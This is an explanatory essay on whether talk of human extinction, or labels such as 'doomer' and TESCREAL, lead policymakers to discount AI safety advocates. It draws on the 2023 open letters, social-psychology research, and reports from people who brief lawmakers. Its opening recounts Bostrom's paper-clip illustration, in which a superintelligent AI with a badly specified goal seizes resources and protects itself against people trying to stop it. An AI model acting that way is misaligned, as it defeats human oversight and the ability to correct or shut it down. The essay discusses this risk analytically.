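# Does talk of human extinction, or the TESCREAL label, make policymakers dismiss AI safety advocates?

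## What is being argued, and by whom

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some AI researchers think advanced AI poses such a risk. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all intellectual tasks, and about losing control of it, so that people can no longer correct or stop it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) summarizes a standard illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system has the single goal of making paper clips. It takes resources from every other activity, works out that people will want to stop it, and begins to protect itself against them. A badly specified goal is enough to cause this, even without malice.

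AI safety advocates press governments to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but they disagree about how openly to name the worst of those risks. Some think that a lawmaker who hears the word "extinction" will dismiss the speaker as a crank, and that opponents can get advocates dismissed in the same way by labeling them "doomer" (a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity), "effective altruist", or TESCREAL. The last is an acronym that the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a bundle of seven ideologies. Other advocates reply that nobody can win strong policy while hiding the danger that justifies it.

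### Where the advocates came from

AI safety had a reputation for oddness before anyone in the field tried to lobby a legislature. The field developed outside universities and politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and his writing drew many of today's researchers into the subject. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum for "rationalists", people interested in how to reason well. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a handful of established academics, including Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then brought the ideas to mainstream researchers, most of whom were unimpressed. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI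 models, compares the feeling to being suspicious of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Most of the money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. It began with causes such as malaria nets and came to rank AI among its chief concerns. Coefficient Giving, the best-known funder with ties to EA, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this.) In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues call the resulting field an "epistemic community", a group with common values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and describe how forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold it together. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried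 committed large sums to the same causes through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt.

So an opponent who calls an advocate an effective altruist can often cite some evidence, even if the advocate has never identified as one. Many advocates who once did no longer do. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety.

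For most of its history this community preferred what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game": jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, where experts could argue for caution in private. The results included Britain's AI Security Institute, the testing and transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set up a transparency regime. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its Act. Protest groups such as PauseAI work in the open instead. According to an attendee's *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, the group asked Congress for a treaty between the United States and China to halt the most advanced AI development, support for a bill called the AI Risk Evaluation Act, and public statements by members about extinction risk.

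### The two statements of 2023

Two open letters carried these ideas into general politics, and people often remember them as one event. They differed a good deal.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked whether humanity should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether it should risk losing control of civilisation. They also proposed many measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits and liability for harm. The word "extinction" does not occur in the body of the letter. The first work in its notes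 is a paper Gebru co-wrote on the dangers of language models.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) reported on it in Fortune a week later. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by early May and has since counted 31,810. Prominent signatories included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Few came from the leading AI companies.

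The second statement, published on 30 May by another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, was a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the companies' leaders did sign. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader from Meta signed. At least one serving lawmaker, Ted Lieu of the US House of Representatives, is on the signatory list of the center's *Statement on AI Risk*.

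In the preamble to that list, the organisers wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they hoped to overcome this by creating "common knowledge" of how many serious people shared the concern. Their director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private, and that he wanted to correct the belief that there were only "a handful of doomers" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The reasoning is that a view seems odd largely because few respectable people appear to hold it, so publishing the names of those who do should make it seem less odd. Hendrycks also said the statement was short because the signatories disagreed about remedies, and a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

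Of the two documents, only the May statement mentioned extinction, and it made no specific demands, whereas the March letter made many. Anyone who cites "the 2023 letters" as proof that extinction talk helped or harmed the case for regulation needs to say which one they mean.

Politicians did respond for a time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper sceptical of the arguments for existential risk, cites the international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and California's SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at such risks. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By July 2025, according to Brookings, policymakers were "inclined to dismiss these concerns as overblown and speculative". Then in September 2026 two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Growing numbers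 of American lawmakers called for new rules, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* for Axios, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Within days, some on the left ridiculed the response. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when existing laws would do, and suggested that the AI companies' finances might be the real reason for a slowdown.

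### The claim as a chain of causes

To say that extinction talk or a label makes policymakers dismiss advocates is to make a causal claim with several steps:

1. A policymaker (a legislator, minister, official or member of their staff) hears an advocate speak of extinction, or hears someone else attach a label to the advocate.
2. The advocate comes to seem odd.
3. The policymaker discounts the advocate, giving the advocate's words less weight than the same words would get from another person.
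4. The advocate's later arguments fare worse, including arguments that have nothing to do with extinction.
5. Policy ends up weaker than it would otherwise have been.

Each step can fail while the others hold, and most of the evidence people offer bears on only one of them. For example, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, allowed that AI might have very serious negative effects but said that these "do not include an army of evil robots", according to a 2024 Politico report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He was rejecting a claim, and caricaturing it. The remark does not show whether he would also give its proponents less credit on another subject, such as whistleblower protection. Likewise, the sentence from Brookings is about dismissing worries and does not mention the people who hold them.

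There is also some doubt about the first step. An advocate who briefs lawmakers writes in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that most of them had not heard of superintelligence or extinction risk. Such lawmakers may have no settled view of the kind of person who holds these ideas.

The third step is hard to observe because politicians are polite. ControlAI, a campaign group, warns in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its account of meetings with British parliamentarians, that lawmakers and their staff will not tell visitors their idea is stupid. ControlAI therefore looks for acts that require some commitment from the lawmaker, such as public support, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. That seems the right standard for everyone's anecdotes, including those of advocates who felt snubbed.

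The last step involves an often unstated comparison with what a milder message would have achieved. An advocate who mentions extinction and gets nowhere might have failed with a milder message too, or might have won a rule that did little about the danger. On the second possibility, Samin (2023) argues in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that some regulation won without mentioning existential risk makes it harder to get policymakers to adopt the kind that would prevent a catastrophe.

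### Words and labels, audiences, hearings and laws

Advocates can choose their framing, meaning which aspect of an issue they put first, but a label from opponents may stick whatever they say. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, reports in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss much of the input that they can link to the field's major funders. If he is right, an advocate with such a funder could drop the word "extinction" and gain little. Advocates can replace a damaging frame with another, but to deal with a damaging association they would need different donors, different messengers or a public defence of the association.

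Policymakers and the public are also different audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, with jobs and children the strongest. This is evidence about what might mobilise citizens, but it reveals little about how a legislator would respond after an hour of questioning an expert. A technology founder new to the field draws the same distinction in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), arguing that extinction is the wrong frame for building public pressure but crediting ControlAI's three-person team with using it to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians. The two audiences do affect each other, since politicians use public feeling to judge how people may vote, and a frame that doesn't move voters may in time weaken the position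 of a lawmaker it convinced.

Weak AI policy is poor evidence that anyone found the advocates strange, because lawmakers who listen to them may still not pass a law. One in three of the lawmakers whom ControlAI met and asked for support gave it publicly, and in doing so acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk, yet Britain's AI bill has stalled. Party leaders, budgets, vetoes and lobbyists can all stop a law that individual lawmakers favour. Segerie (2026) notes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did.

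### The camps

Among people who want stricter policy there are roughly three positions:

- Blunt advocates, such as ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI, whose president Nate Soares argues for stating the danger plainly, believe that lawmakers care about staying alive as much as anyone and chiefly lack information.
- Cautious insiders, of whom Leicht is the most explicit, regard credibility with experts as the field's main asset and fear that a popular movement would tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters".
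- Coalition-builders, such as Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First and the campaigner John Sherman, both of whom appear in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, would start from jobs, children and data centres and reach extinction by what Sherman calls "side roads".

Their critics do not form a single camp either:

- Those who put urgent harms first, as Brookings did in 2025 on the premise (which has dated quickly) that general intelligence was remote, accept that existential risk will need attention eventually and want most effort to go elsewhere for now.
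- Critics on the left, such as Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, see the ideology behind the extinction warnings as itself a driver of the race to build harmful systems, and many of them add that the warnings distract from present injuries, a causal claim that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes apart premise by premise.
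- Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject the warnings outright; *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's view as the charge that they are unfalsifiable religious speculation.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng also opposes the advocates, but part of his complaint conflicts with the advice that they moderate their language. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* (2026), he writes that he respects the intellectual honesty of someone sincerely worried about extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI.

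## How seeming odd could cost an advocate a hearing, now and later

The advice to avoid the word "extinction" assumes that lawmakers are less forgiving than Ng, and it often fails to distinguish two harms. The first is that a lawmaker who finds the speaker odd gives less weight to whatever the speaker says next. The second is that a lawmaker who has heard a poor version of the argument, or has heard someone rebut it, may resist a good version years later, even from somebody else. Psychologists have studied both effects for decades, mostly with students and paid volunteers.

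### Weirdness points

AI safety advocates describe the immediate harm as spending "weirdness points." The standard account of the idea is Wildeford's (2014) post for his fellow effective altruists, *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*. He wrote that people tend to disbelieve an idea that sounds absurd, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming, and more so if few others believe it. He also cited the halo effect, the tendency to let one striking trait affect how we judge a person's other traits. Someone with one strange opinion will therefore seem strange in general, though someone who is normal in most respects can make a strange opinion seem more normal.

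From this he inferred that people will tolerate only so much oddness from any one person. Anyone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, go vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance. Wildeford guessed that they would do much better by picking one of these. He advised readers to dress conventionally and to prefer ordinary policies that are almost as good as radical ones, such as a better tax credit for low earners instead of a universal basic income. He also suggested that effective altruists leave AI risk to MIRI and say little about it elsewhere. Some AI safety advocates would now like to distance themselves from effective altruism, though in 2014 AI was the cause that might embarrass that movement.

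The halo effect and the limited stock of oddness are separate claims. The halo effect is the one mainly relevant to extinction talk, because it could spread a lawmaker's doubts from one subject to another whether or not anyone's stock of oddness is limited. The limited stock matters for how advocates should respond, and Wildeford's advice on that was less cautious than people remember. He recommended starting with a small request and building up, but also starting with a very large request and then settling for a smaller one. An advocate who first asked for a worldwide halt to AI development and then settled for mandatory testing would be following the second piece of advice.

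Wildeford warned that his evidence was not strong and that he was skeptical himself. One commenter added that "weird" covers several complaints, including that a person is unserious and that they are untrustworthy. In politics, these two complaints call for different remedies. An advocate who looks unserious might gain from a suit, a title or a duller opening sentence. But if a lawmaker distrusts an advocate, perhaps suspecting them of hiding their real worry, sounding more conventional could make things worse.

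### Earning the right to be odd

A reader soon told Wildeford that social psychologists already had a name for his currency. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, tried to explain why leaders appear to follow their group's norms closely and yet are the ones who get to change them. He proposed that they conform first and change the norms later. A newcomer who does what the group expects, and does its work well, builds up "idiosyncrasy credit", the goodwill that lets a member depart from the group's norms without losing influence. Hollander defined the amount of credit by how far the person can deviate before the group imposes sanctions. Each deviation reduces the credit, and grave or frequent ones reduce it more. At zero, the group stops regarding the person as a member. He wrote that an American who publicly espoused Communism would very likely exhaust his credit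 fast, and that some fraternity men could get into serious trouble with their peers by growing a beard.

Competence at the group's main task adds to the balance, as do unrelated qualities such as being good company or having high standing outside the group. Hollander noted that the same lapse damages a high-status member's standing less than a marginal member's. If that holds in a legislature, Geoffrey Hinton can warn a committee about extinction and lose little standing, while a 24-year-old policy fellow who uses the same words may lose a lot.

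Hollander's paper presents a theory and reports no experiment of his own, though some studies fit the theory. In 1949 the Hungarian psychologist Ferenc Merei put older children into small groups of younger ones at a nursery. The most successful older children first went along with the group's habits and only later introduced small variations. In 1970 Hollander and a colleague found that elected leaders of decision-making groups were more willing than unelected leaders to suggest ideas that differed from the group's.

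Unlike Merei's children, advocates who visit a legislature do not join the group, so they have no time to conform first. In a half-hour meeting with a member of staff, any credit they have must come from outside, such as from a professorship, a well-known employer or a mutual acquaintance. Someone who has spent a year helping a committee draft whistleblower rules is better placed, and on Hollander's account could raise extinction at the end of that year with less harm to their standing than at the beginning. This is a reason to wait, but not much of a reason to stay silent permanently, because the point of having credit is to be able to use it.

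Other parts of the theory complicate the case for caution. Hollander held that people have a separate balance of credit in each group they belong to, and that what counts as odd depends on what that group expects. Extinction is an ordinary topic on LessWrong. It was a strange one in most parliaments in early 2023, but had become less strange in Congress by late 2026, as legislators' own language changed. An advocate's sense of what sounds odd can therefore be out of date or based on the wrong audience.

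Hollander also pointed out that leaders face expectations specific to their role. If a group wants its leader to innovate, the leader can lose status by taking a safe and passive course. Invited experts could lose status in a similar way. A lawmaker who asks an AI safety researcher to testify presumably expects to hear what worries the researcher most, and may be disappointed if the researcher talks only about deepfakes.

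Wildeford's critics reached some of the same conclusions without the theory. One wrote that certain listeners give more attention to people with unorthodox opinions. The critic's examples were the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn, early supporters of work on existential risk who largely judged ideas by their content and not by who presented them. Wildeford accepted most of this as a refinement. He agreed that points can be earned as well as spent and that famous people have more of them, but said his advice was for ordinary people trying to persuade others.

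By 2022 he had changed his emphasis. He wrote that the effective altruism movement now had enough credibility to be weird, and that weirdness was an asset because it drew attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. He was no longer sure that the 2014 post had done more good than harm. The movement lost much of that credibility when FTX went bankrupt that November. Evidently a group can lose credibility through one associate's conduct, even if nobody has said anything odd.

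Elected politicians are also not much like Rees or Tallinn, because they answer to voters and depend on colleagues, so they have to consider how an idea will sound when they repeat it. A lawmaker may find an unorthodox expert fascinating in private and still decline to be associated with one in public.

### When an odd minority persuades

Other research in social psychology is more encouraging for outsiders. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and two colleagues showed people a series of blue slides alongside two confederates who insisted that every slide was green. According to Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, 32% of the participants called a slide green at least once. The effect was far weaker when the confederates were inconsistent. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) recall that participants who had held out during the session were even more likely to change their responses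 on a later test than those who had given way.

In their own experiment, Moscovici and Personnaz asked participants about the afterimage, the patch of complementary color that people see on a white screen after looking at a slide. They reported that a minority shifted participants' judgments of it too, and shifted them more when the minority's representative had left the room. If lawmakers behave this way, some will dismiss an advocate in the meeting but move toward the advocate's view afterwards, and anyone who counts only visible reactions will miss the change.

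The blue-slide experiment is limited evidence about policy advocates. Participants risked nothing by misnaming a color, the confederates had no reputation that anyone could hold against them, and other laboratories had trouble reproducing the afterimage result. But the 1969 finding counts against the simple view that a group ignores anyone who departs from its consensus. The confederates had earned no credit beforehand and were merely consistent, which is an argument for advocates to say the same thing in every meeting rather than switch between extinction and milder concerns depending on the audience.

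### The same message from a "typical" activist

Experiments that vary the messenger's image but not the message come closer to the situation of an advocate whose opponents call them a doomer. Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) ran three pilot studies and five main ones for *The ironic impact of activists* to find out why people who recognize a need for social change so often avoid supporting it.

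In one of the pilot studies, 228 Americans recruited online described typical feminists and environmentalists in "overwhelmingly negative" terms, according to Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?*. The most frequent descriptions included "man-hating" and "unhygienic" for feminists and "tree-hugger" and "hippie" for environmentalists. In another, 62 undergraduates were less interested in befriending activists who staged protest rallies than those who raised money or organized social events.

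Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes one of the main experiments, which concerned feminism. Undergraduates read a profile of either a "typical" feminist, who took part in rallies, or an atypical one, who held social events to raise funds. They then read an article, supposedly by her, about the unfair obstacles that women face, and stated how far they intended to act on the cause themselves, for instance by getting involved in women's rights initiatives. Those who had read about the rally-goer thought her more militant and eccentric and reported weaker intentions to act. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, suggested that the stereotyped traits accounted for the difference in intentions.

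The team repeated the exercise with 140 Americans and an article on climate change. A third of them read that its author held rallies outside chemical research laboratories, a third read that he organized social events to raise money for grassroots environmental groups, and a third read nothing about activism. Those who read about the rallies were less motivated to recycle or otherwise change their habits than either of the other groups. Participants' reluctance to associate with that kind of activist also helped to explain the result. Since the fundraiser was an environmental activist too, the stereotype seems to have put readers off, rather than activism itself.

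This is real but modest evidence that readers immediately discount what an odd-seeming advocate says. With about 47 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only fairly large differences, so the agreement between the two studies is stronger evidence than either study alone. The finding also applies more directly to labels than to the word "extinction", because Bashir and colleagues changed what readers knew about how the author campaigned and kept the argument the same. To measure the effect of extinction talk, researchers would have to vary whether the author mentions extinction and then ask readers about the author's advice on a different subject.

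The outcome they measured also differs from a political decision. Deciding to recycle more means becoming slightly more like an environmentalist, which people who dislike environmentalists want to avoid. A legislator can take an expert's advice on a testing requirement without joining the expert's group. But politicians have opponents who will publicize their associations, so they could be more reluctant than students to associate with an unpopular group. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

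Nadia Bashir cautioned, in remarks Lewis quoted for the University of Toronto, that her research concerned how people perceive activists, not how activists really are. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel find that stereotypes of activists vary, and that some are positive enough for organizers to use. It would help to know whether lawmakers picture a protester, a professor or a young man from a think tank when they think of an AI safety advocate.

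### How a poor first hearing could do lasting damage

The theory behind the slower harm comes from experiments that the American psychologist William McGuire began in 1961 on how to make people resist persuasion. He took the idea from vaccination. A person raised in a germ-free place looks healthy but has no defenses, and McGuire suspected that beliefs nobody disputes are fragile for the same reason. He therefore used truisms of the day, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal and that mental illness is not contagious.

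He and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis gave some students a supportive defense, meaning arguments for the truism, and others a refutational defense, which mentioned some arguments against the truism and then rebutted them. In a later session the students read a full-strength attack on the belief and rated how much they still agreed with it. Agreement fell considerably among students who had received no defense. The supportive defense did little to prevent this, though students had found it reasonable, and the refutational defense helped much more. In a companion experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire found that the refutational defense also gave some protection against arguments it hadn't mentioned.

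McGuire's explanation was that hearing a belief is open to attack makes people feel it is vulnerable and motivates them to defend it, while seeing a weak attack fail gives them material and practice for doing so. Persuasion researchers use "inoculation" to mean building resistance to an argument by first exposing people to a weak or already refuted form of it. Later researchers extended the method from truisms to contested matters such as politics and health, and found that the protection tends to fade without reminders.

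For AI, the truism would be that machines won't wipe out humanity. Most people assume this, and few have had to defend it. Suppose an industry lobbyist tells a minister that some people believe computers will wake up and hate us, then points out that software has no feelings. The minister has heard a weak version of the argument along with a rebuttal. A year later, an advocate explains that a capable system with a badly specified goal could be dangerous even if it hates no one. The minister may mistake this for the claim the lobbyist rebutted, or may have become practiced at answering such claims.

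An advocate can accidentally produce the same result by making the argument badly and failing to answer an obvious question. Stating the danger bluntly is not enough. In McGuire's design, the attack is a strong argument that nobody rebuts, and it changed the minds of people who had no preparation. So the theory gives advocates reason to avoid weak arguments and to describe their argument before opponents do, but little reason to avoid the word "extinction".

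People who worry that blunt talk will spoil things for later advocates often have something other than inoculation in mind. Several processes could leave a lawmaker unreceptive, and they call for different responses:

| Process | What has to happen first | What the lawmaker resists later | What might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | The lawmaker hears a weak version of the argument and a rebuttal of it | The argument, whoever makes it | Showing early on that the rebuttal answers a different claim |
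| A discredited speaker | The lawmaker decides that a person or group has poor judgment | Anything from that source, on any subject | A different messenger |
| A remembered dismissal | The lawmaker once concluded that the matter was not serious, and recalls the conclusion better than the reasons | Spending more time on it | New events, or colleagues who now take it seriously |
| Crying wolf | The lawmaker hears an alarm, and the time it seemed to refer to passes quietly | Later alarms of the same kind | Warnings that visibly come true |

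Advocates can sometimes tell these apart by how a lawmaker responds later. If a lawmaker who ignored a campaigner listens to a professor making the same case, the problem was the campaigner. If the lawmaker gives the professor the same ready-made answer about robots having no feelings, inoculation is the more likely explanation. A lawmaker who says "we looked at that in 2023" probably considers the subject closed and may have no counterargument prepared.

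### Does any of this happen to policymakers?

No published experiment tests either mechanism on policymakers. A test of the first would give legislators or their staff the same briefing with and without a mention of extinction, then measure how much weight they gave the author's advice on an unrelated bill. A test of the second would go back to them months after a poor first hearing to see how they received a better one. An advocacy group could run a crude version of the first test by randomly varying the opening of its letters to legislators and counting the replies. People who meet officials have described how they respond, but their accounts conflict.

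**False alarms.** The fear of seeming to have raised a false alarm dates back to at least 2023, when well-known scientists were signing warnings about AI and political leaders were promising to study the issue. That year, a member of the existential risk research community wrote in an online post that the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 AI would have brought many benefits and many ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look silly. Leaders would then stop listening just as the real danger approached. The writer compared this with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of the world's resources, which many people remember as a false alarm.

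The proposed remedy was for advocates to say that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, that it may well take more than a decade, and that work has to begin anyway. In the replies, one reader expected AI to keep doing such impressive things that few people would ever see the warnings as a false alarm. Another thought that AI's benefits would make it look harmless, and that critics would accuse "doomers" of having slowed something wonderful.

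So far the first reader has the stronger case. AI has advanced much faster since 2023 than the post assumed, and the quiet decade that would make the warnings look foolish has not begun. The problem could still arise. The 22-word extinction statement gave no date, so the passage of time cannot prove it wrong, but the writer found that colleagues outside the field still came away thinking the threat was very urgent. Hinton had spoken of 5 to 20 years, a range that runs from 2028 to 2043. Extinction itself would leave nobody to credit the advocates, so they can be proved right only about intermediate steps, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year.

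In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, proposes that advocates make those intermediate predictions publicly and together, so they can cite them afterwards. He thinks they could have gained a lot of credit this way when AI began solving the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Correct predictions would have the opposite effect of crying wolf, and would earn advocates Hollander's credit without requiring them to conform. But Segerie also observes that people don't seem to care much when forecasters with good records raise the alarm, which is a reason to doubt that the plan would work.

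His own meetings with ministers' offices suggest that officials can distrust a warning for reasons unrelated to failed prophecies, such as a company's commercial interest. After Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI's skill at cyberattacks, officials asked him whether it was just hype. He had to grant that the company was good at marketing before he could persuade them that the trend was real. He does report that being an advocate has a drawback. International institutions invite CeSIA into technical and diplomatic discussions partly because it seems a serious organization, while groups that only campaign hit a "glass ceiling". He adds that speaking frankly does advocates much less harm than it used to.

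Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, gives the most direct report of a stigma. In *The Moving and the Still*, Ball (2026) describes the AI summit in Delhi that February, where he presented a report he wrote with Anton Leicht. He found that people in global policy circles did not consider the issues of powerful AI a polite subject, and that many thought it "a little discrediting" to raise them. They treated it as settled that frontier progress was leveling off and that small, cheap models would soon catch up.

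Ball was talking about powerful AI, including its benefits, and not specifically about extinction. He thought his audiences understood his message but denied that it was worth hearing. He gives two reasons. The message, if true, threatened their countries' plans and way of life. Elites around the world also saw "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) as an imperialist notion that American technologists were trying to impose on them. A dispatch from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has some of that tone in its scorn for "bloodless visions of 'AGI'" made up of speculative valuations, platitudes and buzzwords.

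The listeners seem to have discounted the speaker's views, but more for nationality and commercial interest than for eccentricity. An American would have gained little in Delhi by dropping the word "extinction" and keeping "AGI", while a Brazilian or Indian scientist might have been able to use both. Segerie similarly writes that if officials distrust the messenger, the answer is to send advocates who are independent of American AI companies. He also notes that Ball changed some minds there with a report in hand, though Ball calls any advances small.

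An advocate who spends much of his time briefing ministerial advisers and senior civil servants in Europe thinks most of them have never discussed the argument, whereas Ball's account implies that officials know it and have rejected it. In an online discussion, the advocate roughly estimated that perhaps 2% of the people he deals with had been exposed to the problem enough to have an opinion. Another 10% or so had formed their view from the little they had heard, mostly dismissals of the kind associated with Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta. The remaining 88% or so, some of them in very important AI governance posts, had never had the conversation. The only policymaker who had ever mentioned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, to him was Lord Clement-Jones, a leading member of the British Parliament's all-party group on AI, who was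 probably sympathetic already.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. People who fly to a global AI summit follow the subject more closely than most civil servants, and an official can know that some Americans worry about superintelligence without having discussed the reasons with anyone. Segerie's impressions fall between the two accounts. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums did not know that serious people see a big problem, but he acknowledges that some others had discussed the concern and dismissed it. In Britain, ControlAI found that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians it briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI of any kind.

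If the 88% figure is roughly right, inoculation can have affected at most about 12% of the officials this advocate meets, because people can't build up resistance to an argument they have never met in either a weak or a strong form. That 12% consists of the informed 2% and the 10% who know the argument mainly through its dismissals. The 10% are the likelier to have become resistant, since what they heard is close to what McGuire gave his students in the refutational condition. The same limit applies to remembered dismissals and to crying wolf, since both require the official to have heard the warning. It does not apply to the immediate discount, which can occur within minutes of a first meeting.

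The estimate is one man's guess about his own contacts, and officials who have "never had the conversation" may still have met the idea. Most officials have seen a film about murderous machines and heard jokes about it, and Obernolte's "army of evil robots" suggests that such a caricature can stand in for the argument. It is unknown whether a joke works as a dose in McGuire's sense, since his rebuttals answered stated arguments and a joke about robots doesn't. Which officials are resistant may also matter more than how many, because a few skeptics who chair committees can stop a bill.

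The 88% figure also means that these officials could still be inoculated against the argument. They are like McGuire's unprepared students, who had never heard anyone attack the truism and gave way when someone did it well. A strong first briefing should move them more than it would move people who have already followed the debate. But if they first hear a weak version of the argument along with a confident rebuttal, the next advocate will have a harder time persuading them, whether or not they use the word "extinction".

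## What the TESCREAL label claims and how far it has travelled

One rebuttal that such an official might hear first is mainly about the people who warn of extinction, rather than AI. In a paper published in First Monday in April 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced these people's fear to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity. Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for these ideologies while the two were drafting the paper, and both were using it in public by the spring of 2023.

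### Seven movements and one worldview

The letters stand for seven movements, in roughly the order they appeared. Torres described them for general readers in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and later defended the grouping on LessWrong in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* The two pieces connect the movements like this:

| Movement | Main idea | Link to the others, according to Torres |
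|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should remake people into "posthumans", who might be immortal or far more intelligent | The "backbone" of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation | The first organized transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s; Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part |
| Singularitarianism | Technological change will outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI improves itself | Its leading figures, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were active Extropians |
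| Cosmism (the modern kind) | People will merge with machines, upload their minds and spread through the universe | Its founder, Ben Goertzel, was an Extropian who later worked at Yudkowsky's institute |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better | Yudkowsky founded it |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can, using evidence and reasoning | It grew out of Rationalism |
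| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics | Effective altruists developed it, together with Bostrom |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the First Monday paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures in the TESCREAL movements, investigative reporting on the movements' projects and finances, and histories of eugenics. They divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin, and its followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer or none. The second emerged in the 1990s, when it seemed that genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres doubt second-wave thinkers' claim that they have nothing to do with the bigotry of the first wave, and offer the TESCREAL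 movements as the leading example of the second.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the seven ideologies share a history and many members, and that all promise a paradise and warn of an apocalypse, much as some religions do. They also say that these communities share the prejudices of first-wave eugenics and its preoccupation with IQ, and have a great deal of influence in the technology industry.

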